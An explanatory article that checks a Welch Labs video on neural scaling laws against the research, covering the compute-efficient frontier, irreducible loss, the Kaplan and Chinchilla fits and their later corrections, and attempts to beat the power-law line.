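# The Welch Labs video on neural scaling laws and how accurate it is

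## What the video says

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes those numbers step by step until the program predicts its data well. Neural scaling laws describe how the prediction error falls as researchers add parameters, data or computing power. The error follows a smooth curve, regular enough that researchers can forecast the error of a large network from experiments on small ones. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a well-known set of these laws for language models in January 2020.

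Welch Labs' *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why* is a 24-minute animated YouTube video about neural scaling laws. Stephen Welch, who runs the channel, published it on 13 September 2024, according to Neil Gunther's *Does the Efficient Compute Frontier Represent New Physics?* (2025). The line in the title is the lower edge of the training runs plotted on a graph. Welch asks whether this edge is a law of nature or a by-product of the way people build AI today, and he presents a theory that derives it from the geometry of the data.

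### Welch and his channel

Welch started the channel in 2014 because he was frustrated with the available material on neural networks, he said in a June 2025 interview for The Aperiodical's *-e^iπ to Watch*, a series on mathematical video channels. He went full time in 2024, the year of the scaling video. He aims to make one video of about 20 minutes each month, using hand drawing and computer animation, for high-school and college students and anyone else with some technical background. He picks one clear question and answers it with a good deal of history. The scaling video takes this approach, following a single question through a few years of work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

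When the interviewer asked for highlights of the channel, Welch named the scaling video, which he thought "came out pretty well", and his work on imaginary numbers and Euler's formula. He raised no doubts about the video's argument. He was writing a book about AI, due that December, but did not say whether it would cover scaling laws.

Before the full video, Welch Labs uploaded a series of clips of about a minute each, including "Neural Scaling Laws", "The efficient compute frontier" and "Emergent Properties of Language Models". The question was already circulating by then. Gunther cites an X user who asked on 23 August 2024, three weeks before the video, whether we have found a "fundamental law of nature for building intelligent systems".

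Welch's published description gives the video's central question and a long reference list. Two written summaries give the order of the argument. One is a December 2024 blog post by alby13, *Why Can't AI Models Cross This Line*, and the other is an anonymous, apparently machine-made digest under the video's own title, *AI can't cross this line and we don't know why*. The outline below paraphrases Welch throughout because it is based on these sources and viewers' notes, not a transcript.

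### The curves and the line beneath them

Welch opens with a graph of language models in training. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The graph's horizontal axis shows compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training has used so far. The vertical axis shows the loss, a measure of prediction error where lower is better.

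Each curve shows one model's loss, which drops quickly at first and then levels off. A larger model levels off at a lower loss but needs more compute to get there, so its curve lies further to the right. With enough models, the curves form a common lower edge, which marks the lowest loss that any of them reaches at each amount of compute. This edge is called the compute-efficient or compute-optimal frontier, and on logarithmic axes it is close to a straight line. By definition, none of these curves can lie below the edge, but its straightness is a finding, as is the fact that a much larger model, which OpenAI trained later, landed close to its continuation.

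(The phrase has a second use. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning has a "compute-efficient frontier" on a chart of model size against amount of data, where it marks the best balance of the two for each budget.)

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that features prominently in the video, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3,640 petaflop-days to train, or 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Dividing that by 6N gives about 300 billion tokens of training text.

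The straight line on the graph is the mark of a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. In symbols, L = a × C^(−α), where L is the loss, a is a constant and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how steeply the loss falls. Gunther puts the exponent for the frontier at 0.05. With that value, and an invented starting loss of 4, the numbers run as follows:

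| Compute (relative) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 4.00 | 3.57 | 3.18 | 2.83 | 2.52 | 2.25 | 2.00 |

Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. On ordinary axes the curve falls steeply at the left edge and then looks almost flat, because more than half of the fall happens in the first thousandth of the horizontal axis. Logarithmic axes give each tenfold step the same width. Taking logarithms turns the formula into log L = log a − α log C, which is a straight line with slope −α. The same data can look like a stall or like steady progress depending on the axes, so a viewer of the video has to notice which kind is on the screen.

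OpenAI found such a law for compute, for the number of parameters and for the size of the dataset. Each law holds when the other two quantities are not the bottleneck. 12 Grams of Carbon's *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper* explains this condition, and alby13 mentions it in passing for model size. A huge model trained on very little text, for example, will not follow the curve for model size. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, matters little within reasonable limits. Similar curves appear for models of images and video, which is partly why the pattern looks more fundamental than a peculiarity of text.

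### An ideal gas law for AI

In the video's description, Welch asks, "Have we discovered an ideal gas law for AI?" The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas without describing individual molecules. Physicists first found it by measurement and only later derived it from the motion of molecules, and real gases depart from it at high pressure. A scaling law could likewise be real and useful but hold only within a certain range, so the question is more modest than it sounds. According to alby13, Welch also considers the possibility that the trend reflects the limits of present methods and that a new approach could break it. Gunther took up the question at a physics conference in March 2025 and used a model from queueing theory to argue that the frontier is not a new law of nature.

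Welch is also more cautious in the video's description than in its title. Near the end of the reference list, he adds two papers that "appear to pass the compute efficient frontier".

GPT-3 is his first evidence that the trend is predictive. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and released GPT-3 in the middle of that year, and the model's loss was close to the prediction. The curve had not yet begun to flatten, which suggested that larger models would do better. alby13 links this result to OpenAI's decision to invest heavily in scale, and so to GPT-4, whose training reportedly cost over $100 million.

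There is less public evidence for GPT-4. *Scaling in Machine Learning* (Aldighieri, 2025) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which a forecast from smaller models closely matches GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems. But OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis to make GPT-4's compute equal 1, so the chart doesn't show how much compute the model used. That is presumably why Welch's references include a separate group of links to leaked details of GPT-4's training.

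Forecasting the loss also doesn't predict what a model will be able to do, because particular skills can change abruptly while the loss, an average over a great deal of text, falls smoothly. alby13 gives the example of arithmetic, which seems to appear once a model reaches a certain size. This point probably comes from the video, since Welch lists a paper on such emergent abilities and had made a clip about them. The warning that good training text is running short may be alby13's own addition.

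### Why the loss cannot reach zero

If the line kept falling forever, enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Welch says text itself prevents this, for a reason that depends on what the loss measures.

As dynomight explains in *First principles on AI scaling*, a language model is tested by feeding it new text a word at a time and checking how well it would have predicted each next word. The model's prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives 0. These values are in nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in the test.

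Welch contrasts this score with a simpler one, the difference between the prediction and the right answer. Under the simpler score, the penalty is 0.9 when the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and only 0.999 when it has a probability of 0.001, although the second prediction is far worse. The logarithm separates them clearly, with penalties of 2.30 and 6.91. alby13 overstates this growth by writing that the penalty rises exponentially with confidence in a wrong answer. The penalty has no upper limit, but each halving of the correct token's probability adds only 0.69 nats.

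Now take the phrase "A neural network is a…", the example in alby13's account of the video. Many continuations are good English, and nothing in the phrase settles which one a given writer chose. Suppose, to keep the sum short, that writers continue with one of four words, in 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of cases. The best a model can do is to assign exactly those probabilities. Its average loss is then

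0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 1.28 nats.

A model that gives the most common word a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01 has a very low loss in 40 per cent of cases and a very high loss in the rest, for an average of 2.78. The lowest average any set of probabilities can achieve is 1.28, which is the entropy of the choice. The average of this entropy over all text is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. Splitting Infinity's *On AI Scaling* makes the same point with fair, independent coin tosses. Each toss has one bit of entropy, or 0.69 nats, and no amount of data or compute will make the next one easier to predict.

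Real text is more predictable than coin flips in some places and less in others, so researchers have to estimate the floor from the curves. The video uses Google DeepMind's estimate of 1.69 nats per token. A predictor with that loss is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens.

Splitting Infinity treats a similar estimate, 1.82, as bits, but such estimates are in nats, and 1.82 nats is about 2.6 bits. OpenAI's chart of GPT-4's loss uses bits per word, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains, so these numbers can't be compared directly.

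If the loss has a floor, the straight line at the start of the video can't continue indefinitely. A pure power law stays straight on logarithmic axes and falls towards zero. With a floor added to the power law, a plot of the total loss flattens as it nears the floor. Aldighieri notes that OpenAI's team recognised this in 2020. The straight line can still be an excellent description of the range that OpenAI measured.

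### The data manifold

About sixteen minutes in, Welch explains a possible cause of the pattern. His example is MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so its 784 brightness values make it a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Nearly all points in that space look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, where similar images sit close together. A handwritten 7 can lean further or grow thicker and still be a 7, and each change is a small movement along the surface. The intrinsic dimension of the data is the number of independent directions of movement along that surface.

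On this view, training examples are like survey points on a landscape. When there are more of them, they lie closer together, and a network can follow the surface in finer detail. Researchers call this resolution-limited scaling. It predicts that the scaling exponent depends on the number of dimensions of the manifold, with the loss falling faster when there are fewer.

The theory comes from two papers, *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, which is first in Welch's reference list, and the later *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. Welch also links to a shorter account of both, the Alignment Newsletter's *Theoretical models that predict scaling laws*. Jared Kaplan, the first author of OpenAI's January 2020 study, co-wrote both papers, so the explanation comes partly from the same physicist as the measurements. Neither summary of the video presents the theory as settled,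 and alby13 concluded that much work remains before it can be called confirmed.

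## Checking the graph against the research

The line in Welch's graph comes from OpenAI's January 2020 study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, and the researchers tracked the loss throughout.

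### How the line is made

Each point on the frontier is the lowest loss any model reaches with a given amount of compute. With 0.05 petaflop-days, C ≈ 6 × N × D means that a model with 10 million parameters can be trained on about 72 billion tokens, one with 100 million on 7.2 billion, and one with a billion on 0.72 billion. Their losses would be roughly 3.4, 3.3 and 4.2, according to the study's formula for learning curves. The smallest model has almost stopped improving by then and the largest is still early in its training, so the 100-million-parameter model is the closest of the three to the frontier. Repeating this for every compute budget, with many more model sizes, traces the lower edge of the curves. The slope of a straight line fitted to that edge on logarithmic axes gives the scaling exponent.

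Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law of this kind for each of the three quantities:

| Quantity | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold increase on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% lower |
| Tokens | 0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% lower |

The compute row assumes the best model size for each budget and adjusts for batch size, the amount of text a model reads between updates. The runs all used the same batch size, which wastes some compute, and gave an exponent of 0.057. The researchers estimated how much compute better batch sizes would have saved and recommended the resulting exponent, 0.050, for predictions. They also left one-layer networks out of the fit because the edge has a visible lump where two-layer networks overtake them. These adjustments are small, and the line stays close to straight over about eight orders of magnitude of compute, so the video is right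 to present it as a striking result.

Welch's comparison with the ideal gas law also appears in the discussion section of the OpenAI paper. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in the paper's list of caveats that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also predicted that the line would eventually fail. By its fits, most extra compute should go into a bigger model, so the amount of training text grows slowly. Eventually the line predicts a lower loss than a model could reach with so little text. The paper estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7 nats, but warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Training GPT-3 took more than a third of that compute.

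### GPT-3, images and video

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude and found "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". The models on its chart run from 100,000 parameters to 175 billion. This supports Welch's account of GPT-3 as a successful prediction.

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues tested the same kind of network on images, video, pairs of images and text, and mathematical problems. The loss fell smoothly in all four, but it followed a power law plus a constant, so the curves flatten towards a floor. When the team retrained its image generators to classify pictures, the classification error kept falling with size even where the original loss had levelled off. Welch lists this paper in his references, although it describes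 a flattening curve and his video's title refers to a line.

### DeepMind's Chinchilla study

Two years later, DeepMind repeated the study with larger models and reached a different conclusion about how to allocate compute. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best model size for each compute budget.

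The first estimate takes the lower edge of the training curves, much as OpenAI did, except that each model size gets four runs of different lengths. The best size then grows as C^0.50. For another estimate, the team fixed nine budgets, trained models of many sizes at each one, and fitted a parabola to the losses to locate the lowest point. That gave C^0.49. Finally, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

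L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and the video's floor of 1.69 is this value of E. Under this fit, the optimal model size grows with compute as C^0.46, whereas OpenAI's earlier exponent was 0.73.

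Given ten times the compute, OpenAI's rule is to train a model about 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text, while DeepMind's is to increase both by a factor of roughly 3.2.

DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. The two models also differed in their optimiser and a few other details, so size and training data may not explain the whole gap. In a smaller test at 10²¹ operations, which kept more things equal, a 2.8-billion-parameter model sized using DeepMind's rule beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model sized using OpenAI's.

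DeepMind's 2021 report on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models*, fitted a straight line to models of 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, and Gopher lay noticeably off that line. The report left open whether Gopher had trained for too short a time or the power law was breaking down. Chinchilla's success suggests that too little training was at least a large part of the reason.

### Splitting a fixed budget

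The formula turns the choice between a bigger model and more text into a short calculation. For a fixed C, the relation C = 6ND means that D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves a loss that depends only on N:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N reduces the penalty for model size but leaves less compute for reading text, so the penalty for data grows. The lowest loss is where the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and solving for N and D gives

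N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both powers of C are one half, and a budget 100 times as large should pay for a model ten times as big with ten times as much text.

GPT-3 makes a good worked example. OpenAI spent its compute on 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, where DeepMind's lower-edge estimate would choose about 50 billion parameters and 1.05 trillion tokens. The published formula gives these losses:

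- GPT-3's split: 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00
- DeepMind's split: 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.18 = 1.96

Most of GPT-3's avoidable loss comes from training on too little text. These figures are predictions for models trained on DeepMind's data with DeepMind's tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), so 2.00 is not GPT-3's measured loss. But they mean that GPT-3 could land close to OpenAI's line and still be above the frontier that DeepMind found later. The line in the video shows the best results within a set of runs that trained large models on too little text, though a viewer could easily take it for the best that any model of the time could have done with its compute.

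### An error in the formula

This formula was flawed, though. For GPT-3's compute budget, it gives an optimal model size of only 25 to 31 billion parameters, depending on how the constants are rounded, while DeepMind's other estimates suggest 50 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI worked out why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered the results of 245 runs from a published chart by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss, then fitted the formula again without five outliers.

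DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper did further damage, inflating the data penalty by about 13 per cent. The early stop also explained some suspiciously precise error bars, which would have needed about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

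L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

For GPT-3's compute budget, the best split it gives is about 53 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, which agrees with DeepMind's other estimates. The predicted loss is 1.99, against 2.01 for GPT-3's actual split, so the gap shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.016 nats. That gap is tiny, since changing only the random starting point of a run moved the loss by about 0.02 in OpenAI's 2020 study.

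But the frontier is so flat here that a tiny gap in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. By the corrected formula, a model with a good split between size and training data would match GPT-3's predicted loss with about 40 per cent less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also expresses the move from OpenAI's split to DeepMind's as a multiplier on compute.

The correction, which Besiroglu and colleagues published in April 2024, also raises the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. The video came out five months later and still used 1.69.

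### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 to OpenAI's use of a single learning-rate schedule for all its models. Training programs usually lower the learning rate, the size of each update, towards the end of a run, and the loss drops as they do. A loss measured halfway through a run is therefore worse than the same model could have achieved with a schedule that ended there, which makes short runs look bad. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the gap to a related cause, OpenAI's reliance on the early part of training.

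Two later studies found that the schedule was not the main cause. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to how OpenAI counted parameters. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. OpenAI left embeddings out of N, and DeepMind included them. They are a very small share of GPT-3's parameters, but many of OpenAI's test models were tiny. By Pearce and Song's formula for DeepMind's models, embeddings make up half of all parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, and over four fifths when it has one million. Growing the rest of the network from one million to 10 million therefore makes the whole model only about 3.5 times as large, so counting only the rest makes the best model size appear to rise much faster than it does.

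To check this, Pearce and Song simulated training curves from DeepMind's formula for models as small as OpenAI's, without counting the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't. Switching from OpenAI's type of schedule to DeepMind's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation requires it to fall.

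Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result on two datasets and identified three causes of its disagreement with DeepMind's. OpenAI had not counted the compute of the network's last layer, the warm-up period was too long for small models, and the optimiser settings needed to change with scale. With these fixed, their results agreed closely with DeepMind's, and carefully lowering the learning rate turned out not to be essential. Both studies found the counting problem and arrived at an exponent near 0.50, which leaves little support for OpenAI's 0.73.

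### Why the line bends

The disagreement over model size also affects the line in the video, because the two studies use different formulas for the frontier. OpenAI's is a pure power law. DeepMind's, with the best split at every budget, becomes

L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β) and K is a constant.

With the corrected values, γ is about 0.178. If one subtracts E from every loss first, the result is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Without the subtraction, the slope is −γ × (L − E)/L, which gets closer to zero as the loss approaches the floor. The slope is about −0.07 at a loss of 3 and −0.016 at a loss of 2. The corrected formula gives the following frontier:

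| Compute (operations) | Frontier loss | Fall from the next tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 12.8% |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 7.1% |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 3.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 1.7% |

A straight line with OpenAI's exponent would give 11 per cent in every row. The last row is a long extrapolation, since the largest of DeepMind's nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ operations. Even so, Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature within their own runs, where straight lines fitted to the first, middle and last third of the frontier gave different predictions.

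Pearce and Song showed that OpenAI could have missed the bend because a short piece of a gentle curve looks straight. They generated data from DeepMind's curved formula, restricted it to small models, excluded embedding parameters, and fitted a pure power law. The fit was good, with an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, not far from OpenAI's 0.057.

GPT-3's results are harder to reconcile with this. DeepMind's formula predicts a much flatter frontier by GPT-3's compute budget, yet OpenAI's chart shows hardly any departure from the straight line. Some of this may be because the studies used different text and tokenisers, which changes the loss. OpenAI's 2020 law gives a loss of about 1.76 nats for GPT-3's compute, below DeepMind's corrected floor, so the two sets of losses clearly aren't on the same scale. The text also affects how soon a floor bends the line.

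### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI used a curve with a floor to forecast GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss, to the losses of smaller models trained by the same method. These models used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and tested it on internal code that was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

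This is better evidence than a line drawn through results already known, and Welch is right to give it weight. It supports a particular use of scaling laws, in which a company keeps its training recipe fixed and extrapolates the loss for one kind of text. It doesn't favour a straight line over a curved one, since the formula includes a constant. It also doesn't test whether a different recipe could have done better with the same compute.

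### What newer fits have changed

DeepMind's equal split has held up well in later re-examinations. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with different ways of counting the models' parameters, then deliberately distorted the counts in four ways. The main results survived fairly large distortions, although systematic errors could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters change with compute.

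*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that DeepMind's formula is a relatively poor fit to DeepMind's own data, and that a small neural network predicts the losses better. But according to the network's predictions, the best model size still grows as C^0.48 and the best amount of text as C^0.50. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also refit the data and found exponents of 0.51 and 0.49.

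The other numbers are less settled. *Neural Scaling Universality* fixes some exponents on theoretical grounds and gets a best ratio of about 36 tokens per parameter, while Besiroglu and colleagues got about 20. Its floor is 1.76, between the original 1.69 and the corrected 1.82. A model with a loss of 2.00 could improve by 0.31 nats if the original floor is right, 0.24 if this one is, and 0.18 if the corrected one is. So the answer to the video's question, how far the line can fall, is much less precise than the two decimal places suggest.

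Part of the problem is how the curves are fitted. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about training and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions, and that many papers don't report enough detail for anyone to repeat them. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the parabola method. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found that formulas fitted only to models with a single ratio of tokens to parameters did much worse on models with other ratios. On those models, DeepMind's formula explained on average 78 per cent of the variation in loss, and OpenAI's explained 50 per cent.

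Researchers have also tried to replace both formulas. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the two. In most of the paper's tests, the new formula predicts unseen losses more accurately than DeepMind's. On the most distant predictions, the improvement ranges from a sixfold cut in error in one test to almost none in another.

Companies now often build models whose loss is above the frontier, so even a perfect formula for the frontier would not describe them. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers often train one on far more text than the rule recommends and accept the higher loss.

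## Whether models can cross the line

The line in Welch's graph is by definition the lower edge of the training runs plotted on it, so a better run would move the line down rather than cross it. In the same way, a runner who beats a world record sets a new one. Read literally, the video's title is therefore true of any set of models, however badly trained.

The claim that models cannot cross the line can be tested only if the line stays fixed. One can extend the line OpenAI fitted in 2020 to larger amounts of compute and check whether a different training recipe can get below it.

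### What could change

In the power law L = a × C^(−α), which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, the loss can fall because C grows, a shrinks or α grows. A larger C moves a model further along the same line, as happened with GPT-3. A smaller a moves the whole line down without changing its slope. For example, if a new recipe needs only a tenth of the compute to reach any given loss, the formula becomes a × (10C)^(−α), which is the old loss multiplied by 10^(−α). A larger α makes the line steeper, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a larger fraction.

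The table compares these cases, starting again from an invented loss of 4 and an exponent of 0.05:

| Compute (relative) | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Ten times as efficient | 3.57 | 2.52 | 1.79 |
| Exponent of 0.06 | 4.00 | 2.64 | 1.75 |

The more efficient recipe crosses the old line at once, but its developers still gain only 11 per cent from each tenfold increase in compute. The steeper line starts with no advantage, but its advantage grows as compute increases. A more efficient recipe can therefore produce models below the old line, contrary to the claim that none can get there, and still have the same diminishing returns.

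OpenAI's 2020 study already showed that the line depends on the type of network. It compared transformers, the type used in GPT-3, with LSTMs, an older type, trained on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. A graph of LSTMs alone would also have had a lower edge, but at a higher error.

Even keeping a model on the line as it grows is difficult. Its internal signals must remain stable, and settings that suit a small model can make a large one perform badly. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, landed off the line set by smaller models in the same family. Such failures don't show in a smooth frontier, because bad runs lie above it.

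### Choosing better training examples

Welch lists two papers as appearing to pass the frontier. One of them, *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), studies data pruning, which means ranking the training examples by difficulty and discarding some of them before training. The paper starts from the idea that a power law implies a lot of redundancy, because a network that has already seen many examples usually learns little from another random one.

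The theory covers a perceptron, a very simple network that separates two classes with a single flat boundary. With randomly chosen examples, its error falls in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of examples. If a fixed share of the hardest examples is kept, meaning those closest to the boundary, the error falls exponentially at first, then in proportion to 1/P again. The error keeps falling faster than the power law only if a larger share is discarded as the original collection grows. If the collection is small, keeping the easy examples works better, because the network can learn from them roughly where the boundary lies.

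The gain also depends on ranking the examples accurately. If the boundary used to rank them is 10 degrees off the true one, keeping less than 24 per cent of a very large collection brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46 per cent.

Sorscher and colleagues then trained image classifiers on three standard collections: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (small pictures) and ImageNet (photographs). In all three, with enough initial data and aggressive pruning, the error fell faster than a power law. On SVHN, the error followed a power law again when a briefly trained network ranked the images, but fell faster when that network was trained ten times as long. On ImageNet, most of the ten ranking methods the team compared did poorly, and even with the best they could discard only about 20 per cent of the images without losing accuracy.

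This is evidence for a steeper curve, but on a graph of classification error against the number of images kept, rather than a language model's loss against compute. Someone still has to collect and rank the discarded images. The classifiers also often did better when they trained on the smaller set for as many steps as on the full one, which uses up much of the compute that the smaller set would save.

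The result matters more for the video's explanation of the line, because the manifold theory assumes that examples are drawn at random from the manifold, whereas pruning chooses which examples to keep. A reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), argues that methods that score individual examples generally fail when they keep 30 per cent of the data or less. Pruning would have to work in that range to beat the power law by a wide margin.

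### A short second round of training

The other paper on Welch's list, *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022), describes further training of PaLM, a finished Google language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM had learned only to predict the next token. The team trained it for 20,000 more steps on the same data and called the result U-PaLM. In half the new exercises, the model had to continue a passage whose opening it could read in both directions, and in the other half it had to fill in missing stretches of text. The extra training used 1.3 billion tokens and about 0.16 per cent of PaLM's original compute.

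They gave this treatment to several partly trained copies of PaLM and compared the results with ordinary PaLM on 26 language tasks. One U-PaLM matched the final PaLM's average score after about 1.08 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM. By the paper's count, PaLM used 2.35 times as many operations. When both models were fully trained, U-PaLM did better on 21 of the 26 tasks.

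U-PaLM therefore shows a shift to a better curve with almost no extra compute, but again not on Welch's graph. Tay and colleagues used task scores partly because the losses of the two training methods are not comparable. If the same compute saving applied to the loss, an exponent of 0.05 would mean the loss fell by about 4 per cent. The results also don't establish that the curve is steeper. The team had enough compute for only three starting points with the largest model. The benefit was still growing at that size, but it shrank towards the end of training for the 8-billion-parameter version.

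PaLM was also easy to beat because it was trained on only 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter, while DeepMind's rule recommends about 20. A model that beats PaLM's curve may not beat the best model that could be trained with the same compute. Welch's wording, "appear to pass", fits both papers.

### OpenAI's own argument that the line must break

The 2020 study forecast a breakdown near 10,000 petaflop-days because two of its laws conflict. Under its rule for dividing up compute, the amount of training text (D) grows with compute (C) as C^0.26. Under its data law, the lowest possible loss falls as D^(−0.095), which is roughly C^(−0.025). The compute law has loss falling as C^(−0.050), twice as steeply, so its predicted loss must eventually drop below that limit.

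The study's rounded constants give these values:

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss predicted by the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 100,000 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.41 |

Here the crossing is nearer 100,000 petaflop-days, at the edge of the tenfold margin that Kaplan and colleagues allowed for. They conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, and that its loss there, which they estimated at 1.7 nats, might be roughly the entropy of language. DeepMind's floor of 1.69 is close to that estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the two studies' losses are not on the same scale.

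DeepMind's Chinchilla study removes most of the conflict. If training text grows as C^0.5, the loss predicted by the data law falls as C^(−0.048), almost as fast as under the compute law. The predicted barrier resulted mainly from training huge models on too little text. Training PaLM took about 29,000 petaflop-days, so developers had reached the compute range of the supposed breakdown by 2022. The entropy of text still sets a floor on the loss.

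### How fast recipes improve

Researchers measure a better recipe by the compute it saves. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, uses over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text collections to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 64-fold in four years, enough to put a model about 19 per cent below a line with OpenAI's exponent. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. At 22 months per halving, the compute needed would fall only 4.5-fold in four years.

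In a newer experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of data and model design. They took a representative public recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data improved models as much as using 12 times the compute would, and newer model designs as much as using 3.7 times the compute. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, which is slower than Ho and colleagues' central estimate but well within their interval.

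Patel and Han couldn't use loss to compare models trained on different datasets, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their largest runs also used only about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. But the result shows a weakness in the idea that one line describes all of AI, because a scaling law holds the data fixed, and better data may have been the largest source of progress.

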